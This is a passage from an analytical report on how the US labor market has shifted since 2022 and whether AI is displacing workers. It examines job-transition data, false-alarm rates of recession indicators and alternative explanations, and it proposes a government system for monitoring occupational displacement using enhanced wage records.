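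Revelio Labs also measures change inside jobs, using the activities that workers list on profiles and employers list in advertisements. According to Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026), historically about 4 percent of activities would have had to change to restore the previous year's mix. By mid-2026 the figure was about 8 percent, and 94 percent of the change was within occupations. This fits the rise in activity switches that Ahn and Carollo found in the household survey. But people now use chatbots to write résumés and job descriptions, which could change the listed activities even if the work stays the same.

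Revelio Labs sells this data to investors, companies and governments, so the tracker also advertises its product. The company has published figures that make AI's effects look smaller. It also withdrew one chart from the July edition and noted the removal. But outsiders can check the results only by using the company's data and its software for classifying jobs.

### Are more people changing careers?

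In 2025, about 38.5 percent of Americans who changed jobs also moved to a different category of work, such as from engineering to finance. The share was 35 percent in 2019, according to Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026). About half of the increase had happened by 2023, when few firms had adopted generative AI.

The increase could be a sign of displacement if people are leaving fields where jobs have become scarce. Over two years, advertisements fell by 15 percent for data analysts and 25 percent for research scientists, both common starting points for people who move into AI jobs. The increase could also be a sign of opportunity, since advertisements over the same period rose by 33 percent for AI engineers and AI project coordinators and by 28 percent for data center technicians. Pay data would help distinguish between these explanations, but the published analysis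 doesn't include any.

The share of job changers who switch category could also have risen because fewer people are moving within their own field. Suppose 100 people changed jobs in 2019 and 35 of them changed category. If 85 people change jobs in 2025 and 38.5 percent of them change category, that is about 33 people, fewer than in 2019 even though the share is higher. This pattern is plausible in a low-hire, low-fire market, where firms have less reason to recruit from direct competitors.

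Moves into AI jobs probably explain little of the national figure. The company ranks destination roles by how fast their intake of career changers is growing, so a role that barely existed in 2023 can top the list while employing few people.

Revelio Labs concludes that workers are moving to where demand is strong, not being pushed out of the labor force. The data can't show that workers aren't being pushed out, because they cover only people who changed jobs and so omit anyone who lost a job and didn't find another. The 3.5-point increase is therefore weak evidence of displacement, but it doesn't rule displacement out.

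### Predicting changes from online discussion

Cao and colleagues tested whether people start discussing language models online before the job market changes. They used a collection of Reddit posts and news articles about uses of language models, labeled by the occupation of the users. For each of 13 occupational groups, they compared the monthly volume of discussion with four outcomes:

- the number of job advertisements on the website Indeed
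- the number of people starting jobs minus the number leaving, as a share of everyone in the occupation
- how long people stayed in a new job
- the gap before people's next job, which the study calls unemployment duration

The last three come from about 4 million LinkedIn profiles. If 30 people start and 40 leave in a month in an occupation with 1,000 workers, the second measure is −1 percent.

Their first method was a *Granger test*, which checks whether one series helps to predict another. In its simplest form, it uses two equations:

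advertisements this month = a + b × advertisements last month

advertisements this month = a + b × advertisements last month + c × discussion last month

If the second equation fits the data better by more than chance would explain, discussion helps to predict advertisements. Longer versions of the equations include several earlier months. The test doesn't show that discussion causes the change, or whether more discussion means more advertisements or fewer.

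The second method was stricter because it tested the equations on months that had not been used to fit them. Cao and colleagues fitted the equations to ten months of data and forecast the outcome one month and three months ahead. They then moved the window forward by a month and repeated the process.

| Outcome | Groups in which earlier discussion had predictive value in the Granger test | Groups in which discussion improved forecasts |
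|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Healthcare (1 month earlier), computing (5), architecture, arts and education (about 7) | Eight groups, including computing, healthcare, law and education |
| Starts minus departures | Architecture, arts, business, computing, education and management (mostly 1–3) | Business, arts and management |
| Time in a new job | Computing (1–5), education (2) | Computing |
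| Gap before the next job | Arts and education (1–2) | Arts, education, business, healthcare and life sciences |

Cao and colleagues also charted the share of new jobs that were moves into AI work. The share rose during and after surges in discussion, but they didn't formally test the relationship.

Cao and colleagues' formal tests use too little data to support their claim that online discussion is a reliable leading indicator. The tests cover only 25 months, from June 2022 to June 2024. A Granger test that looks back seven months estimates 15 parameters from those observations. The rolling forecasts give at most 15 predictions one month ahead and 13 three months ahead for each group.

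The study also tests 728 combinations of 13 groups, four outcomes, two sources of discussion and seven possible delays. About 36 of them would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, or about seven at the 1 percent threshold used in the study's chart for advertisements. Some of the results are hard to explain, such as hospitals changing their advertising within a month of a burst of posts about chatbots. The study's summary also gives the delay for education advertisements as one month, but the detailed results put it at about seven months.

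The timing is also a problem, because discussion of language models surged while higher interest rates and cuts at technology companies were reducing hiring. Discussion and hiring could therefore move together for unrelated reasons. A better test would fix the equations as they stood in June 2024 and check how well they predict the months since. Until someone does that, online discussion is an interesting idea for a warning signal, but there is little evidence that it works.

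### Speed, accuracy and access

Revelio Labs publishes employment statistics, including hires and departures by occupation, the day before the official monthly jobs report, which contains the unemployment rate. For January 2021 to July 2025, Revelio Labs reports two different correlations, 0.74 and 0.80, between monthly changes in its total employment figure and the official payroll survey. Either is a good match, since the correlation between the government's own payroll and household surveys was only 0.31.

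But the match is for total employment, and a government looking for displacement would need hires by occupation. No official American source counts those every month, so nobody can check the profile data on them against a benchmark. The published hiring and departure rates are also consistently lower than those in JOLTS, the official employer survey, partly because profiles miss many seasonal and short-term jobs.

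The hiring rates are also slow to show changes, because each one covers the previous 12 months. Analysts using the monthly counts could see a change sooner, but those counts are noisier and depend more on the model's estimates of late updates.

The tracker's figures can also change quickly. In the September 2026 edition, Revelio Labs put the gap in advertisements between the most and least exposed occupations at 29 percent, compared with 40 percent in July. It also put the share of activity change within occupations at 89 percent in July, compared with 94 percent in the first release. The 89 and 94 percent figures may refer to different months, or the company may have revised its method. An official would need to know whether the 11-point drop in the advertising gap over two months came from a change in employers' behavior or in the company's software.

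## Whether the transitions moved first, and whether AI moved them

American job openings began to fall in 2022, about a year before unemployment began to rise. That is the clearest lead in the data since 2022, but AI can't have started the fall, because ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Job finding among workers exposed to AI is more relevant, but it fell at about the same time as their unemployment rose, and researchers published the evidence only in 2025 and 2026. AI probably explains some of the weak hiring in exposed jobs, especially of young people, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from other causes.

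### Lead times in past business cycles

JOLTS, the monthly survey of employers, began in December 2000, so the recession that started at the end of 2007 is the only ordinary downturn with JOLTS data from well before it began. BLS identified when each series changed direction at firms of different sizes.

| Series | Small firms | Medium firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings rate began to fall | September 2007 | April 2007 | November 2005 |
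| Hires rate began to fall | September 2005 | September 2005 | December 2006 |
| Quits rate began to fall | 2005 | 2005 | April 2007 |
| Layoffs began to rise | May 2008 | September 2008 | Start of the recession |

Openings, hires and quits all started falling before the recession, from three months to more than two years ahead. Their lead over unemployment was shorter. The unemployment rate was still at its low of 4.4 percent in May 2007. For the private sector as a whole, hires and quits peaked six months earlier, in November 2006, but openings peaked only one month earlier. JOLTS comes out about a month after the unemployment rate for the same month, so openings gave no usable lead.

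An official also could not have recognized the peak in quits at the time. When the recession began, monthly quits were 9 percent below their peak. They also fell that far between September 2005 and April 2006 and between May and September 2012, and both times they recovered within a few months.

There is less evidence on job-to-job moves, because the records start in 1994 and cover only three recessions, one of them caused by a pandemic. In the corrected series by Fujita and colleagues, moves peaked in early 2008, after unemployment had started to rise. They were a better signal in the recovery from the pandemic. In October 2021, the Roosevelt Institute noted that job-to-job moves had returned to a level that normally goes with unemployment well below 4 percent, although unemployment was 4.8 percent. By February 2022, unemployment was 3.8 percent, according to BLS. It was already falling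 quickly in October, so the moves indicated how far it would fall, not when it would start falling.

Flows are more useful for forecasting unemployment than for spotting turning points by eye. In the simple two-flow model, the job-loss and job-finding rates show where unemployment is heading. Barnichon and Nekarda (2012), in *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment*, built a forecasting model from such flows. Its typical near-term error was about 30 percent smaller than the next-best forecast's, and it did especially well around large recessions and turning points.

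*Quits, Layoffs, and Labor Supply* (Ellieroth and Michaud, 2024) sorts people who left work between 1978 and 2024 into those who quit and those who were laid off. More than a third of laid-off workers didn't look for another job, so the usual job-loss rate misses them. Layoffs best predicted unemployment one quarter ahead, and quits best predicted it two or more quarters ahead. Ellieroth and Michaud link this to workers' expectations, since people are less willing to quit when they think jobs will be hard to find. But the quits they studied are moves out of work, so the result doesn't show that job-to-job moves predict unemployment as early.

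How early transition data moved in past recessions may also be a poor guide to AI. Fujita and Ramey (2006), in *The Cyclicality of Job Loss and Hiring*, found that downturns begin with a rise in the job-loss rate. Ellieroth and Michaud found that layoffs push up unemployment at the start of most recessions, a few months before a fall in job finding adds to it. The slowdown after 2022 began with a fall in hiring instead, and layoffs stayed low.

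### How often the alarms were false

Economists have counted false alarms most carefully for rules that combine unemployment with job vacancies. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, used three-month averages of both rates:

unemployment signal = latest unemployment rate − its lowest point in the past 12 months

vacancy signal = highest vacancy rate in the past 12 months − latest vacancy rate

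combined signal = the smaller of the two

The Sahm rule, proposed by the economist Claudia Sahm, uses only the unemployment signal. When it reaches 0.5 percentage points, a recession has probably started. Across the nine American recessions from 1960 to 2022, the rule detected the start 2.1 months late on average. The unemployment and vacancy signals tend to give false readings at different times, so requiring both to rise let Michaillat and Saez lower the threshold to 0.3 points without adding false alarms. The combined signal was 0.8 months late on average. Each month's figures come out early the next month, so even this rule identifies recessions slightly after they begin. Vacancies don't always help. In 2008 they fell slowly, and the combined signal was two months later than the Sahm rule.

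Neither rule gave a false alarm between 1960 and 2022, but the researchers chose the thresholds to achieve that. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) describes a broader search that built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancies and kept only those that had caught every recession without a false alarm. With so few recessions, some indicators could pass by luck.

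Both of the simpler rules then gave false alarms of recession in 2024. The combined signal crossed its threshold that spring and reached 0.54 points in August, which Michaillat and Saez translated into a 48 percent probability of recession. The Sahm rule crossed its threshold in August too. Unemployment had risen, but the economy kept growing. An official watching for AI displacement would face the same problem with far fewer past cases to calibrate against.

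### The record since 2022

The table sets out what each American series did and when the figures became public.

| Series | What happened | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| All job openings | Fell from 2022 | About six weeks after each month |
| Advertisements for exposed jobs, relative to others | Already falling before November 2022; gap stopped widening after 2023 | New York Fed analysis, 2026 |
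| Job finding among the most exposed workers | Fell from late 2022; high-exposure, high-adoption workers recovered somewhat in early 2026 | Ahn and Carollo, July 2026 |
| Job-to-job moves | Fell after 2022; recovered overall from late 2025, later for exposed workers | Ahn and Carollo, July 2026 |
| Young people's employment in exposed jobs | Fell relative to other jobs from late 2022 | ADP study, August 2025 |
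| Unemployment among the most exposed workers | Up 1.4 points from late 2022 to May 2026 | St. Louis Fed, September 2025, for exposed occupations generally; Ahn and Carollo, July 2026 |
| Total unemployment | Low of 3.4 percent in April 2023; 4.6 percent in late 2025; 4.0 percent in November 2026 | Usually early the following month |

The fall in openings gave a lead of about a year, even allowing for publication delays, but it was misleading. Michaillat and Saez's vacancy signal began to rise in 2022 and peaked in 2023, so early that it would have wrongly indicated a recession. They suggest that the pandemic had left vacancies unusually high for a given level of unemployment, so employers could withdraw many job ads before job seekers noticed much difference.

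Quits were about 3 percent of employment a month in early 2022. By November 2025 the rate was 2.0 percent, and there were about 7.1 million openings, nearly 900,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment had by then risen to 4.6 percent from 3.7 percent two years before, according to Bersin's *Yes, AI Is Really Impacting The Job Market. Here’s What To Do*. Quits started falling before unemployment rose, but both quits and openings started falling before employers had much AI to use.

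Ellieroth and Michaud find that part of the first rise in unemployment came from more people joining the labor force, and that weaker demand for workers added to it about a year later. People who join the labor force to look for work raise unemployment at once, even if employers are hiring as much as before.

Among exposed workers, job finding and unemployment moved roughly together, as the two-flow model implies. ADP had monthly payroll records throughout, and a government with access to them might have noticed the gap among young workers in 2024. But the first study appeared in August 2025, when total unemployment had been rising for over two years.

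Total unemployment may be the wrong benchmark for the lead, though. It fell in 2026, while the shortfall of young people in exposed jobs grew in the ADP data. The payroll records therefore contained information about young workers that might never have appeared in the unemployment rate.

### Explanations other than AI

High interest rates should slow hiring of every kind at firms that depend on credit. The within-firm comparison by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the Census working paper's estimate both find that interest rates don't explain all of the decline among young workers, but neither rules out a larger role for rates. When credit is expensive, a firm may first cut the projects that pay off years later, and these may employ many developers and analysts. A comparison within firms would not remove that effect.

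If employers were only correcting for over-hiring during the pandemic boom, employment in AI-exposed jobs should have stopped falling once it returned to its earlier trend. In the ADP data, young people's relative employment in these jobs fell more than twice as far as it had risen.

The boom was especially large in technology, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a decline among young workers in exposed jobs when they excluded computer occupations and, separately, information companies. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis of more recent data, which found a growing link between AI exposure and unemployment outside technology, in finance, telecommunications, technical services and administration.

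Wilkins also reports a calculation by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian that productivity growth in information, professional services and finance, the industries that use AI most, rose from 2.2 to 5.0 percent a year after 2022. This is some evidence against weak demand as the main cause, because weak demand would normally reduce output as well as jobs. But a firm that sheds surplus staff also produces more per worker, so the increase could come from AI or from firms correcting over-hiring.

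**The tax treatment of software.** From 2022, American firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software developers' pay, in the year they spent it. They had to spread the deduction over five years, or 15 for research abroad. For example, a software firm with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' pay would have made no profit, but it could have deducted only $100,000 of the pay in the first year. It would have owed 21 percent tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000.

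The tax change should have reduced hiring of developers but not of bookkeepers or customer service staff. The decline among young workers in the ADP data remains when computer occupations are excluded, which suggests that the tax change wasn't its main cause. It could matter more for Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group, which includes many developers. If it did reduce developers' hiring, that hiring should recover soon after July 2025, when Congress restored the full deduction for domestic research.

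**Remote work and offshoring.** Jobs that people can do from home are easier to move abroad, and many of them are also exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people fell in exposed jobs whether or not the work could be done remotely, which weakens offshoring as an explanation. A more direct test would check whether the same companies were hiring for the same roles in other countries, which American payroll records can't show.

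Lower immigration should make jobs easier to find, so it can't by itself explain why exposed workers found jobs less often. But if fewer immigrants compete for jobs in construction and cleaning, job seekers there will do better, and exposed workers will look worse by comparison even if nothing has happened to them. Comparing exposed workers with their own past avoids this problem, and their job-finding rate fell on that comparison too.

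In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, says the market for entry-level jobs is weak because employers expect AI to automate the work and because the number of young people with degrees is growing faster than the number of jobs that require one. An excess of graduates should hurt young people in every job that requires a degree, whether or not AI can do it. Controlling for degrees halved the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the jobs most exposed to AI, so the excess of graduates could account for up to half of that decline.

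**Uncertainty.** Ahn and Carollo suggest that low hiring and low firing may be a response to uncertainty about the economy and what language models will be able to do. A firm can act on this uncertainty without using any AI. For example, a firm might spend $18,000 to recruit and train a clerk whose work is worth $8,000 a year more than the clerk's pay. If the job lasts three years, the firm gains $6,000. If there is an even chance that software will take over after one year, the job lasts two years on average and the firm expects to lose $2,000, so it doesn't hire.

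AI is the reason for the lost opening in this example, but the software does none of the clerk's work, so the loss isn't yet displacement. If the software doesn't work well, the hiring should return, whereas openings lost to working software should not. Surveying employers about why they aren't hiring could help distinguish the two cases, but only if they answer frankly.

Asking workers is less informative. In early 2026, Gallup asked people who were out of work after a layoff why they had lost their jobs, and only 1 percent named AI as the main reason. Many may not have known the reason, and the question leaves out people who were never hired.

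### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

The November 2026 estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, depends heavily on the assumed trend. Irwin and Brown put white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, against 33.4 million if it had stayed on its 2005–2019 path.

The path extends about seven years past the data it is based on, so a small change in its growth rate has a large effect. If it grew by half a percentage point less each year, it would reach about 32.3 million, and the shortfall would be fewer than 400,000 jobs. If it grew by half a point more, the shortfall would be about 2.7 million, close to the three million that Levanon estimated from the faster growth of 2015–2019. The retirement of the large postwar generation is one reason to expect slower growth than before the pandemic.

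In the report, white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 from April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Measuring the decline this way doesn't require a trend, but it does depend on the starting month, and April 2023 came soon after the hiring boom. White-collar employment must have been about 32.6 million that month. If the trend was growth of 1 to 1.5 percent a year, it would have put employment at 31.7 to 32.3 million. Employers therefore had roughly 300,000 to 900,000 more white-collar workers than that, which looks like over-hiring.

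A correction should have brought employment back to the path, but employment ended up 1.5 million below it. We can't tell from employment totals whether something besides the correction was reducing white-collar jobs or the path is too high.

The report's researchers argue that the missing workers were never hired. Job counts also can't show this, because they fall the same way whether employers lay people off or don't replace workers who leave. Unemployment claims do support the researchers' argument. New claims were below 200,000 a week in mid-September 2026, which Berger described as even lower than in the first half of the year.

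The report's evidence on entry-level jobs is more specific to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. That average includes the boom years, when employers short of staff may have been unusually willing to hire beginners.

### Displacement or a frozen market

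The case for early displacement rests on which workers were affected. Unemployment rose most among workers exposed to AI, whom a slump usually affects least. Young people fared worse in jobs that AI can automate, while older workers in exposed jobs did not, and Danish firms that adopted AI early cut back on hiring, mainly of people under 30. Low layoffs are consistent with this explanation, because employers can shrink gradually by not replacing workers who leave.

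A low-hire, low-fire market could produce much of the same pattern without AI. A firm with 1,000 workers that replaces everyone who quits hires 30 people a month if 3 percent quit, but 20 if 2 percent quit. Its hiring falls by a third even though it has cut no jobs. People with jobs keep them, so the loss falls mainly on the young and the unemployed. Openings and quits began to fall before ChatGPT, and so did advertisements for AI-exposed jobs relative to others. In the larger Danish worker survey, young people's employment fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

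This explanation accounts well for the general fall in hiring, but less well for the differences between exposed and unexposed jobs. To explain those, its defenders have to add that interest rates, tax changes or the number of graduates hit exposed jobs hardest. Each of these may have done so, but the explanation then depends on several separate causes. The displacement explanation fits the timing poorly, since the fall began before the technology was available.

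The hiring recovery of 2026 is the first real chance to compare them. The hires rate rebounded in March but was still far below its pre-pandemic level, according to EPI's *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis* (2026). In September, job postings on Indeed stopped falling year over year for the first time in almost four years, which Berger judged a very slow recovery. Total unemployment also fell, though in November this was partly because people left the labor force.

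Job finding and job-to-job moves recovered somewhat among workers with high exposure in industries that use AI heavily, in a year when AI improved and spread. That recovery would be unexpected if working software had permanently closed off exposed jobs, so it favors the frozen-market explanation for experienced workers. Its timing also fits two of the other causes, because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by 1.75 points between September 2024 and December 2025, and the tax deduction for developers' pay had just returned. The recovery also fits Ahn and Carollo's suggestion that employers have become less uncertain about AI. However, the group is mixed, so firms could be hiring more engineers to build AI systems while still hiring fewer people to do the work those systems take over.

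By June, young workers had not shared in the recovery, and their shortfall in exposed jobs was larger than a year earlier. This favors displacement but is not decisive, because the within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs is now small, and employers may turn to beginners only once experienced people become hard to find. If the shortfall persists after employers start competing for staff again, a frozen job market will no longer explain it.

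## How a government could build a monitoring system

Economists still disagree about why employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but a government can start watching for displacement before they agree. It needs a system that shows which occupations are taking on fewer people than they lose, and staff who can find out why. The biggest gap in the United States is the lack of a national record of each worker's occupation. Better records alone would not be enough, because most alarms are false when few occupations are in trouble.

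### The steps

No government yet runs a complete system. Based on evidence so far from payroll, survey and tax records, a reasonable design would have six steps.

1. Sort workers into about 400 occupations, and count those under 26 separately, because the drop in hiring showed up there first.
2. Every quarter, count the people who entered and left each occupation, where the leavers went, and how many of the occupation's unemployed workers found a job.
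3. Compare each occupation with its own past and with less exposed occupations that have a similar share of graduates, similar scope for remote work and similar growth during the pandemic.
4. Raise an alarm when the gap passes a threshold that officials fixed and published beforehand.
5. Have statisticians who don't answer to the labor minister check each alarm for coding errors and seasonal patterns.
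6. Send investigators to find the cause, and release large sums only after they report.

The most useful single measure is probably the ratio of people entering an occupation to people leaving it. It stays near 1 in a frozen job market, where fewer people leave and fewer enter, and drops if employers stop replacing leavers. The ratio is less helpful for young workers, who are also hurt by a frozen market, so for them it matters more to compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones.

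Officials could set the alarm threshold by testing the rule on records from 2015 to 2019. Language models can't have caused any alarms in those years, so the test would show how often the rule goes off for other reasons. The economy was calm in that period, so the test should also include the recession years 2008 and 2009.

American officials can now base their comparison groups on BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), published on August 27 alongside its job projections for 2025 to 2035. The categories don't distinguish between AI automating a job and AI helping someone do it, and BLS warns against reading them as forecasts of worker replacement, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. BLS expects computer and mathematical occupations, many of them highly exposed, to grow by 7 percent over the decade, compared with nearly 4 percent for all occupations.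 California's Employment Development Department (EDD) is working to combine the state's employment data with measures of this kind, according to its *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*.

Exposure scores shouldn't trigger a warning by themselves. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) scored 236 occupations in fields such as finance, law and healthcare, and projected that 93 percent would be at moderate risk or higher in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. The projection comes from assumptions about how fast AI will spread, not from observed job moves. Even if it is right, a warning that covers nearly every occupation studied doesn't help an official decide where to look first.

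### How many alarms would be false

Suppose the system watches 400 occupations and AI is displacing workers in 10 of them. Each quarter, the rule catches 80 percent of the occupations in displacement and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

true alarms = 10 × 0.80 = 8

false alarms = 390 × 0.05 = 19.5

An official would get about 28 alarms, of which only 8, or 29 percent, would be true. Healthy occupations outnumber displaced ones by 39 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than true ones.

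The problem is worst when displacement is just starting. If AI is displacing workers in only two occupations, the same rule gives one or two true alarms and 20 false ones. Once AI is displacing workers in 50 occupations, 40 of about 58 alarms are true, but by then officials would have little need for the warning.

Officials could avoid most false alarms by acting only when two sources, such as payroll records and wage records, flag the same occupation in the same quarter. If the errors in the two sources are unrelated, the chance that both wrongly flag a healthy occupation is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, which is about one false alarm among 390 healthy occupations. The chance that both correctly flag a displaced occupation is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Requiring one source to flag an occupation two quarters in a row gives the same figures.

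The rule may miss an occupation in one quarter and flag it in the next, so the table also gives totals for a year. The last column doesn't include the time it takes to publish the data.

| Rule | True and false alarms in a quarter | Occupations rightly and wrongly flagged within a year | Average time for a displaced occupation to trip the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, one quarter | 8 and 20 | 10 and 72 | 4 months |
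| Two sources, same quarter | 6 and 1 | 10 and 4 | 5 months |
| One source, two quarters running | 6 and 1 | 9 and 3 | 8 months |

Over a year, either kind of confirmation still catches nearly all the displaced occupations and removes about 95 percent of the false alarms. Both take four to five months longer than acting on payroll records alone. The two-source rule looks quicker in the table, but waiting for both sources adds another three and a half months, because ADP's payroll figures come out after about six weeks and linked wage records after about five months.

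In the simple two-flow model, that delay would cancel any lead that transition data have over unemployment. The delay matters much less when an occupation shrinks because employers hire less, since such a decline takes years.

These figures assume that errors in the two readings are unrelated. This is roughly true of sampling noise, but a change in tax law or a slump in house building can lower the hiring figures in every source for several quarters. If half of the false alarms came from real events like these, about 10 healthy occupations would set off an alarm under the two-source test each quarter instead of one, and only 6 of 16 alarms would be due to AI. A signal that lasts two quarters is also weak confirmation if each figure is a 12-month average, because consecutive quarterly averages share nine months of data.

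Whether a rule can catch 80 percent of displaced occupations depends on the data. The household survey covers about 125 people in an average occupation. If employers hire 2 percent of the occupation's workforce each month, the survey records seven or eight hires a quarter, and even a halving of hiring would usually be hard to tell from random variation. National wage records that included occupations would cover about 400,000 workers in the same occupation and 24,000 hires a quarter. If random variation were the only source of error, a rule using these records would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2 or 3 percent fall in hiring.

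### What an alarm should trigger

More expensive responses should require more confirmation. Suppose an inquiry costs $50,000 and a retraining program costs $5 million. Responding to 20 false alarms a quarter would waste $1 million on inquiries, which a national government can afford, or $100 million on retraining. Confirmation reduces false alarms to about one a quarter, which would cut the waste on retraining to $5 million.

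A single alarm should therefore start an inquiry. Investigators would call the occupation's largest employers and ask who does the work now, whether the firm is hiring for the same role in another country, and whether it has stopped hiring permanently or only paused. With a deadline of about three months, the inquiry would finish around when the confirming data arrive.

Retraining money should wait for both the confirmation and the inquiry, because training people for the wrong occupation also harms them. Carol Rogers, who directs a business research center at Indiana University, made this point to a Senate subcommittee in July. *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers* (2026) explains that a Senate bill would link federal projections of AI's effects to states' lists of in-demand occupations, which determine which training programs get federal money. An error in the projections would then put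 workers in the wrong courses.

Income support shouldn't depend on an alarm, because laid-off workers need it whatever the cause. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026, would cover more kinds of workers and extend unemployment benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to 52 when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

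A trigger based on the national unemployment rate would almost never respond to AI displacement in a few occupations. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group is 4 percent of the labor force. If every worker in that group lost their job, the national rate would rise only to about 8 percent. A trigger based on how long people from each occupation stay out of work would respond much sooner, though with more false alarms.

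### Which alarms matter most

Officials with a dozen confirmed alarms would still have to decide which to deal with first. Displacement costs some workers much more than others. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimate how well workers in each of 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs, which they call adaptive capacity. Their index combines four things:

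- savings that people can spend quickly, minus debts, because savings let people search for longer
- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, with more weight on those the government expects to grow
- how many jobs there are nearby
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, who find it harder to get rehired

Exposure and adaptive capacity are positively correlated, at 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million have above-average capacity, such as managers and other professionals. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce in the study, are in the bottom quarter for capacity, and most of these do clerical and administrative work. This group's share of local workers is highest in college towns and state capitals in the Mountain West and Midwest.

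Suppose the system confirms that 1,000 management analysts and 700 secretaries have lost their jobs to software. If a secretary typically loses twice as much income as an analyst, the secretaries' total losses are 40 percent larger, so the secretaries should come first.

The index works better for layoffs than for hiring cuts. It counts older workers as vulnerable and young ones as adaptable, but the clearest losses in the payroll data are among people under 26. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that even a modest loss early in a career can compound into a large one, and they test versions of the index that include the share of workers under 25. The index also describes people who already work in an occupation, so it doesn't measure the savings or skills of people who haven't been hired. A government that ranked alarms by adaptive capacity alone might put junior programmers near the bottom.

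### Occupation in wage records

Adding occupation to unemployment insurance wage records would improve monitoring more than any other change. Congress has required employers since the 1980s to report each worker's name, Social Security number and pay every quarter, and most states ask for little else. Economists call more detailed records "enhanced".

The number of states that collect workers' occupations depends on the definition. The education foundation Strada (2023) found that 21 states and the District of Columbia collected some combination of job title, pay rate and work location, so a state could be counted without collecting occupation. When Evermore and Raderman (2026) contacted states for *The case for enhanced wage records*, officials in six, including Colorado, Michigan and Ohio, said they collected less than the researchers had thought, or no extra data.

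Four states require occupation codes on the quarterly reports, according to Insperity's *Including SOC codes on unemployment tax returns*, a payroll company's help page:

| State | Start of the requirement |
|---|---|
| Alaska | 1980s |
| Washington | Late 2022 (with penalties from early 2024) |
| Louisiana | Early 2023 |
| South Carolina | Early 2024 |

The start date for Alaska comes from Evermore and Raderman, and the date for Washington's penalties from the Washington Employment Security Department's *About SOC codes*. Washington also accepts a job title instead of an SOC code, which is a problem for national statistics because BLS doesn't regard occupation data from different states as comparable.

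The four states have roughly 5 percent of American jobs, or about 20,000 workers in an average occupation. If monthly hires equal 2 percent of that number, the combined records would include 1,200 hires a quarter. On the same assumptions as before, that is enough to detect a fall in hiring of about 10 percent, so a trial could begin without waiting for Congress. Alaska's records might also show whether hiring into routine office jobs fell before employment did, although the state is small and depends heavily on oil and gas.

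If every state's records included occupation, the government could fill in a transition matrix for nearly the whole workforce each quarter. It could see whether fewer people were becoming bookkeepers, whether former bookkeepers had found work, and in which occupations. Some states also collect the dates people start and leave jobs. Those dates would show which job changes included a spell out of work. Current federal records can't show this reliably.

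Employers sometimes report the wrong occupation codes. State officials told Evermore and Raderman that some businesses list every employee under one code, so a hospital might report its nurses and cleaners as doctors. If the hospital corrected the mistake in one quarter, the records would show hundreds of doctors becoming cleaners, and the system could raise a false alarm. Some states are considering asking for each person's job title and letting software assign the code. Titles would be easier for employers to report, but the same title can cover very different jobs, such as "associate" at a law firm and at a supermarket.

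Evermore and Raderman don't estimate what the change would cost employers, but the work should be modest for a small firm. A business with 50 workers that spends five minutes classifying each one would need about four hours at the start, and about two hours a year after that if it replaces half its staff annually. Large employers and payroll companies object mostly to different requirements in every state. A single national standard would remove most of that burden.

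Money is a bigger obstacle for the states. Federal funding for running their unemployment insurance systems has fallen by a third since the mid-2000s, adjusted for inflation, and state officials often named funding as a barrier. Evermore and Raderman suggest that Congress require the extra data, or that the Labor Department offer states a model law and money to carry it out. The idea has support across the political spectrum. The *Modernizing Employment Data Act* (2026), a model state law from the conservative America First Policy Institute, would add an occupation code, work location, hours and type of worker to the reports.

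### Data on who uses AI

Occupation records would show where hiring has fallen, but not whether the employers hiring less are the ones using AI. The Danish studies could test this because Statistics Denmark linked survey answers about AI to workers' records. At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, urged Congress to do the same with American business surveys, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

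The Census Bureau already asks firms about every two weeks whether they use AI. Rogers reports that nearly 20 percent said yes in February 2026, with state figures ranging from 11 percent in Arkansas to 29 percent in Massachusetts. If the Bureau linked those answers to wage records that include occupations, it could compare hiring of young bookkeepers at firms that use AI and firms that don't. But a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot from one that has automated its billing, so Rogers wants a standard set of questions on how firms use AI in particular tasks.

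AI companies have more detailed evidence, because their systems record what customers use them for. The most useful data for monitoring would be a monthly table of tasks by industry and region, showing how often the AI did the whole task and how often it only helped. Companies could share this table without sharing any conversations. The government would need figures from all the large providers, because a bank that switched providers would appear in the first provider's table to have stopped using AI.

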